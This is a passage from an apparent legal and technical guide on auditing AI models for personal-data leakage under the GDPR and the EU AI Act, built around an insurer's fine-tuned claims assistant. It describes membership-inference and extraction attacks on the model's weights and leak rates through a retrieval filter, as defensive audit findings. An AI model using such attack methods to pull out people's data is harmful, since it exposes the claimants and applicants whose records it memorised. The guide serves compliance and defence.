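|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | Regulators decide case by case. A developer that relies on its legitimate interests has to count the unlawful training against itself. |
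| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | Regulators ask whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | None, as long as using the model involves no personal data. |

A developer with a doubtful dataset therefore has a lot to gain from claiming that its model is anonymous, but the EDPB says an assertion is not enough. The insurer is in the second situation, because another company trained its base model. It should keep the test results it requested from the developer in its file, along with a note on the sources of the training data and any rulings against the developer.

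### Anonymous for one organisation, personal for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such comments are not automatically personal data for a recipient that can't work out who wrote them. But the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

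The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines apply this reasoning to anonymisation in general. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, describes this approach as "relative", meaning the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

Suppose the insurer's model can reproduce policy numbers but no names or other details. The insurer can look up each number in its database, so the model is personal data in its hands. Its status elsewhere depends on the recipient:

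- **A cloud company that runs the model on the insurer's instructions.** The EDPB judges the data from the insurer's position, so the model is personal data for the cloud company too.
- **A university that uses the model for its own research.** The EDPB judges the data from the university's position. If the university has no reasonable way to link the numbers to people, the model may be anonymous there.
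- **A university that is likely to pass the model on.** If a later recipient may be able to identify claimants, the model is personal data for that recipient and indirectly for the university.

A contract that forbids the university to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB doesn't treat it like a legal ban. The company also shouldn't rely on a recipient having no motive to identify people, since motives change and people can be identified by accident. The insurer's table of attackers is useful as legal evidence because each row describes what one kind of person can access and already knows. Companies that find this too complicated can use the EDPB's simplified approach, which ignores the differences between recipients. Data that pass are safe to treat as anonymous, but some anonymous data will fail.

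The draft also supports the use of control groups. To decide whether an inference relies on a person's record, the EDPB prefers to trace how someone reached it. If that isn't possible, as with an opaque model, it suggests comparing the result with one produced without that person's record. Auditors make this comparison with reference models. In the earlier diabetes example, the 21 extra correct answers for people in the training data would, by this standard, be evidence that the model contains personal data.

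The EDPB describes an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary, but the attacker can only guess which of its many answers is right. The EDPB considers such an attack ineffective. An auditor's count of how often each wrong answer appeared is therefore legally relevant too.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. Its 2024 opinion refers regulators to the most recent guidelines on anonymisation, so the final version will also affect how they judge AI models. The draft says that companies don't have to redo assessments they made under the previous guidance from 2014, but recommends checking from time to time whether identification has become easier. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so an attack that the insurer grades as high effort today may need a lower grade next year.

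In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that could go further than the guidelines by amending the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That conflicts with the EDPB's position on the university that passes the model on. The EU institutions were still negotiating the package in summer 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*. An audit report that gives separate results for each attacker would remain useful under either definition.

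### The impact assessment, security and legitimate interests

The insurer's findings belong in several files:

| Finding | Where it goes | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers can get details of colleagues' claims | DPIA, security file, possibly the breach register | Fixes the permission check and searches the logs for real cases |
| 14 letters can be recovered from the weights | DPIA, security file, replies to the six claimants if they ask | Retrains without the letters and limits access to the weights |
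| Membership test works on the weights | DPIA, legitimate-interest assessment | Limits access to the weights |
| The assistant guesses at pregnancies | DPIA, legitimate-interest assessment | Blocks health questions that a claim doesn't require |
| No leaks through the chat window | DPIA, as an upper limit with the number of outputs | Repeats the test after changes |

A DPIA has to come before the processing, so the insurer should have written one before it fine-tuned the model. The audit replaces the DPIA's estimates with measurements. For each finding, the DPIA should give the grade, the remedy, the person responsible and the date of the retest. If a high risk remains after the remedies, the insurer has to consult its regulator before going ahead.

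The GDPR's security rules also call for regular testing of the measures that protect personal data. An audit that compares answers before and after the filter is one such test, and the 8 remaining leaks in 1,000 requests are evidence that the filter isn't sufficient.

A company that relies on its legitimate interests has to name a lawful and specific interest, need the data to pursue it, and balance it against people's rights. Test results matter for the last two conditions. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in training data with invented ones. If the insurer fine-tunes a copy of the assistant on letters with invented account numbers and the copy writes equally good replies, the insurer will struggle to argue that it needs the real numbers.

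In the balancing test, the EDPB considers the risk that attacks reveal who or what was in the training data, and how likely that is given the safeguards. Measures that the law already requires don't count as extra safeguards, so the insurer can't count repairing its permission check. It could count letting claimants opt out of training without giving a reason, or waiting some weeks between collecting letters and training on them so that people have time to object.

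### Requests for access and erasure

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their data, and the company normally has one month to answer. When a claimant asks, the insurer can search its claims database and the training letters by name. To check the model, it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the claimant's letters with those it assigns to held-out letters. If nothing stands out, the reply should describe the test instead of promising that the model contains none of the claimant's data. Asking the assistant about the claimant is a poor substitute, because it may invent details or reveal someone else's.

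Erasure is harder, because deleting a letter from the files doesn't change the weights. The insurer has three main options for the model:

- **A filter** that blocks the claimant's details. It works at once but leaves them in the weights.
- **Further fine-tuning** that replaces the details with invented ones, as Ha and colleagues did with Whiteout. It is cheap but may leave traces.
- **Retraining** without the letters. It is the most reliable, provided that other claimants' letters don't contain the same details.

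Scanning the model before and after can show what each option achieved. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of an account number from 0.4% to one in 100,000, while account numbers in held-out letters have a probability of about one in ten billion. The number is now much harder to extract, but the model retains a trace of it. Someone with the weights who makes 1,000 attempts a second would have an even chance of getting the number within about 70 seconds.

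The right to erasure has conditions, and the insurer may have to keep a claim file for legal reasons even if it no longer needs the letter for training. If it trained on the letter unlawfully, the claimant can request deletion, and a regulator can order it without a request. The EDPB also suggests that developers let people report that a model has reproduced their data, and include the prompt, so that the developer can repeat the leak and test a remedy. Such a report would help someone like Fernando, the engineer whose phone number chatbots gave out as a shop's. He would want the number corrected, and the operator could check the correction by repeating the customers' questions.

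### When a finding becomes a breach

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads, for example, to unauthorised access to personal data. An authorised auditor who extracts an account number on a secure computer has found a weakness, which is not normally a breach. The insurer then has to find out whether anyone else has exploited the weakness.

The insurer's retrieval test exposed no real person's data, but the permission check may have failed in the same way for real claims. The insurer should search its logs for every passage the assistant retrieved for a handler who had no right to see it. If the logs don't record retrieved passages, the insurer can't rule out a breach, and it should start recording them.

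If the insurer finds real cases, its duties depend on the risk to the people concerned. It must record every breach, notify the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely, and tell the people concerned if the risk is high. The risk is probably low if a handler bound by confidentiality saw a colleague's claim for a broken window, and much higher if a claimant received a stranger's diagnosis. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would limit notification to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours.

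If the model's weights were stolen, an old finding could become a data breach. An outsider could then obtain the six claimants' account numbers, and the insurer already has the list of people affected. A company that had considered its model anonymous would have to reassess whether it still is. The EDPB's draft mentions incidents that expose information on which an assessment of anonymity depended, such as a leaked customer database that lets outsiders link policy numbers to names.

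CNIL doesn't automatically blame a provider when a breach exposes personal data from its model. The provider may escape liability if it documented a sufficient analysis, if an unforeseeable advance in attacks later made extraction possible, and if it responded correctly. This is a strong reason to date the audit record and list every attack tested. CNIL also recommends giving users a way to report leaks, such as a button in the interface.

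If a company trained its model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to delete the data concerned. If deleting part of the dataset isn't possible, the EDPB allows regulators to order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both. Regulators have to consider the risks to people, how serious the infringement is, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the company can fix the problem by retraining. A company that can identify the affected records and show with a scan that retraining removes them has a much stronger case against an order to delete the model.

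### How regulators have used tests so far

The Irish regulator's published accounts of its work on AI describe document review much more than attacks on models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services, including some from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. It assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments, descriptions of security measures and compliance documents. Its summary doesn't mention extraction or membership tests.

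The Data Protection Commission's report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on attacks or memorisation. Companies take part in the supervision it covers voluntarily, usually before launching a product, and most cases ended with recommendations. Transparency was involved in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The commission replied that explaining the processing afterwards doesn't replace informing people beforehand. An insurer that wants to keep its audit results confidential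 for security reasons therefore still has to tell claimants that it trains AI on their letters.

The commission has also used its stronger powers against the social network X. It sought orders against the company in Ireland's High Court, as Hayes Solicitors' *DPC Publishes its Annual Report for 2024* describes. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. The inquiry concerns whether X may use the data at all, which a leakage test can't determine, as the South Korean case against Scatter Lab also showed.

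On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had committed not to train on private messages. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR whether or not the model later reveals a message. It said it would make sure the companies keep these commitments, but did not say how.

Regulators in other countries may ask for different evidence. When the EDPB published its opinion, a policy adviser at the campaign group EDRi warned in Euronews (2024) that the broad discretion it leaves to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The UK's Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. According to Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, these broadly match the EU's but differ in practical detail, including the documents required and the treatment of sensitive data. A company operating in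 both the EU and the UK should check its audit file against both sets.

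## Using the results under the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Audit results can be included in several documents the Act requires, although it doesn't require a privacy audit by name. These documents don't replace those required by the GDPR, because the Act leaves the GDPR almost entirely unaffected.

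### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules that matter for an audit concern high-risk systems and don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of July, the EU had not adopted a separate proposal to change the GDPR's definition of personal data.

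| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to make clear that a chatbot is an AI system; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent |
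| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not answering questions about claims. If the insurer used the same fine-tuned model to build a second tool that reads health insurance applications and suggests a premium, the high-risk rules would apply to that tool from December 2027. The addiction clinic's relapse model would probably be a medical device, so the clinic would have until August 2028 to comply.

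Older systems can stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If the insurer starts using the pricing tool in November 2027, the rules will apply only once the insurer significantly changes the tool's design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The duties to monitor a system after sale and to report serious incidents have formally applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so the duties have little practical effect before then.

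### What an audit supplies for a high-risk system

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, according to the amended text on the European Commission's website. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a foreseeable leak should be included in this analysis. The provider also has to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". An auditor who set the matching rules and cut-offs in advance already has such metrics.

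Suppose the insurer decides that at most one in 1,000 requests for another applicant's file may succeed, and wants to show this with 95% confidence. It then needs about 3,000 test requests with no leaks, or about 4,700 with one leak. The claims assistant, with 8 leaks in 1,000 requests, would fail. The Act doesn't set the threshold, so a provider could choose a lenient one and pass. A reader should check the provider's reasons for the threshold, since the provider has to explain in its technical documentation why its metrics are appropriate.

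**Data governance.** Article 10 covers the quality and origin of the training data, possible biases and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection, but it doesn't require a leakage test. An audit can still contribute its lists of duplicates and rare records. CNIL suggests removing rare records to reduce memorisation, which can conflict with Article 10's requirement that the data represent the people the system is meant for. If the pricing tool's data include 40 applicants with a rare disease, removing their records would protect their privacy but could lead to wrong premiums for other people with that disease. The insurer can instead test whether differential privacy reduces the leakage enough without removing anyone.

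The Omnibus also gave more companies permission to use health and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This permission doesn't cover leakage tests, so an auditor who needs real diagnoses must rely on an exception in the GDPR. The insurer also can't give an outside auditor access to sensitive data it holds under this permission, because the rule forbids access by other parties.

**Technical documentation.** The documentation required by Article 11 must include the items listed in Annex IV, such as the origin of the training data, any third-party models, the cybersecurity measures, test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The audit record needs little more than a signature to meet the requirements for test reports. The requirement to provide all reports is a good reason to include failed attacks. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified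 form once the Commission has written it.

Data protection regulators may read this file too, because under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the authority that supervises the AI system. The insurer should therefore use the same figures in its AI Act and GDPR files, and keep extracted personal data out of both.

**Cybersecurity.** Article 15 comes closest to requiring a leakage test. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against "confidentiality attacks", and the Act's preamble gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. But the article doesn't specify which attacks to run or what result is good enough.

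Article 15 also describes cybersecurity as resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who extracts a diagnosis may not alter any of these, and a claims handler who sees a colleague's file has a valid account. The insurer could therefore argue that Article 15 doesn't cover a faulty permission check, though the fault would still be a risk under Article 9. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

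A declaration that a system meets Article 15 is weak evidence that anyone tested it for leaks. A product can count as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For most Annex III uses, including insurance pricing, the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to check the tests before sale.

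Article 17, on quality management, requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development, including how often to test. The insurer's list of changes that trigger a retest can become one of these procedures. The procedures should be proportionate to the company's size.

**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still meets the requirements. An audit supplies the baseline for these checks. If the filter let through 8 leaks in 1,000 test requests at launch and 20 in 1,000 six months later, the insurer has to find out what changed. Financial institutions, including the insurer, can include this monitoring in their existing plans under financial services law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

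**Incident reporting.** Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, only providers of high-risk systems have this duty. Under the Act, serious incidents include infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawfully disclosing an applicant's diagnosis could be one.

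A weakness that only the auditor has exploited isn't normally a serious incident, just as it isn't normally a data breach. If the same fault exposed real applicants' data, the insurer may have to report it under both the AI Act and the GDPR, and the GDPR's deadline is shorter. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked for examples of how incident reporting interacts with other reporting duties.

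### The missing standards

European harmonised standards are meant to turn these general requirements into specific ones. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for testing resistance to confidentiality attacks.

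The data standard will also leave a gap, because the group drafting it did not standardise the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias. Davenport, who led the group, explained in slides from June 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, that this is a permission and not a requirement, and that the group saw no obvious way to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

Until the standards exist, a provider has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. An audit record that lists the attacks, settings and raw counts can serve as that description for leakage. The insurer should expect to repeat some tests when a cybersecurity standard appears, because the standard may prescribe different attacks or measures.

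### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the insurer's base model, to document training and testing, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It doesn't require a leakage test. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, so the insurer may have no right to it under this article.

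For a high-risk system, the insurer has a stronger claim. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. It's hard to see how the developer of a model with thousands of anonymous downloads would sign such agreements, but the insurer can use the rule to request extraction results.

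Fine-tuning probably doesn't make the insurer the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ten passes through the insurer's 80 million tokens come to 800 million. If the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, the insurer used roughly 0.005% as much computation.

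Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Protecting a model against theft also protects any personal data it has memorised.

Developers can show that they meet Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives no presumption of compliance, unlike a harmonised standard. The Code deals with leakage of personal data only at the edges:

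- **Transparency.** The documentation form covers methods for detecting personal data whose use in training would be unlawful. This concerns what goes into the model, not what comes out.
- **Copyright.** Developers commit to safeguards that stop a model from reproducing protected works in an infringing way. There is no equivalent commitment for people's addresses, although a developer that scans its model for passages from novels could scan for contact details with the same software.
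- **Safety and security.** Developers of models with systemic risk always have to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Privacy appears only among the examples of other risks to consider.

Leakage therefore counts under Article 55 only if it amounts to a systemic risk, meaning one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact across the EU. Leaking one person's phone number wouldn't qualify. An attack that extracted millions of people's records from a widely used model might, but the developer could reply that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models, because much smaller ones memorise too. A developer can comply with the whole Code without measuring how much personal data its model leaks, so the insurer shouldn't treat a signature as evidence that the model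 was tested for leakage.

### What a deployer can do with the provider's audit

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The insurer is both the provider and the deployer of its pricing tool. A smaller health insurer that licenses the tool and accesses it only through an interface is a deployer.

The provider has to test, document and monitor the system. Its instructions for the deployer must include the level of cybersecurity it has tested, so leakage results belong there. Under Article 26, the deployer has to follow those instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. If the deployer needs a DPIA, it also has to use the provider's information in it.

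Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it applies to the smaller insurer. The Omnibus allows the insurer to copy or refer to parts of its DPIA, so it needs to work out the leakage figures only once.

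The smaller insurer can't scan the weights, but it can check how far the provider's audit applies to its own use:

1. **Compare the versions.** The audit has to cover the same model, filter and permission rules. If the smaller insurer connects its own database of applicants, it has to test retrieval itself, because wrong labels in its data could expose files that the provider's test never touched.
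2. **Ask for counts.** If the provider found no leaks in 3,000 requests for other people's files, the upper limit is 0.1%. At that rate, staff who made 20,000 similar requests a year would cause about 20 leaks.
3. **Run a small test.** The smaller insurer enters invented applicants and makes 300 requests across the boundary between accounts. If the true rate were 0.1%, three or more leaks would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so that result would suggest that its setup differs from the one the provider tested. A clean result would add little, since it is compatible with a rate of up to 1%.
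4. **Ask how the provider checked its attacks.** The provider should have run them on a model known to leak, as the insurer did for its claims assistant.

The provider may want to keep its successful prompts secret. The smaller insurer doesn't need them for its assessment if it gets the counts, the types of data and the attacker's level of access.

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or turning another system to a high-risk use. If a broker starts using a general office assistant to set health insurance premiums, the broker takes on the provider's duties, including the tests. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the broker technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its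 assistant into a high-risk system.

### Matching the audit record to both laws

The insurer can use one audit record for both laws. The AI Act column applies to the pricing tool and other high-risk systems. For the claims assistant, the insurer has duties only under the GDPR column.

| Item in the audit record | Use under the AI Act | Use under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Identifies the version and any third-party model (Annex IV); helps to show whether the design has changed since the rules began | Shows which weights a claim of anonymity covers |
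| System | Describes the filters and other components (Annex IV); helps deployers compare versions | Shows which security measures the tests covered |
| Dates | Show that testing came before sale (Article 9) | Show which attacks were known at the time, if a breach occurs later |
| Access | Explains the level of cybersecurity tested (Articles 13 and 15) | Shows whether the tests covered the means that people are reasonably likely to use |
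| Data | Describes the test data (Annex IV); flags rare records and duplicates (Article 10) | Shows which people the tests covered; helps to answer requests for access and erasure |
| Prompts | Form part of the test logs (Annex IV) | Let the company repeat a reported leak and check a remedy |
| Settings | Let the provider repeat a test during monitoring (Article 72) | Let a regulator judge how thorough the tests were |
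| Code | Documents the testing procedure (Article 17) | Lets a regulator or second auditor check the method |
| Matching rules | Serve as metrics defined in advance (Article 9) | Separate a real person's details from chance matches |
| Attacks | Show which confidentiality attacks the provider tried (Article 15) | Show which attacks on the EDPB's list remain untested |
| Raw counts | Show whether the system met its thresholds (Article 9); give a baseline for monitoring (Article 72) | Give the likelihood of a leak for the DPIA and the analysis of anonymity |
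| People | Identify who has to sign the test reports (Annex IV) | Show who ran the tests, and with what skills |
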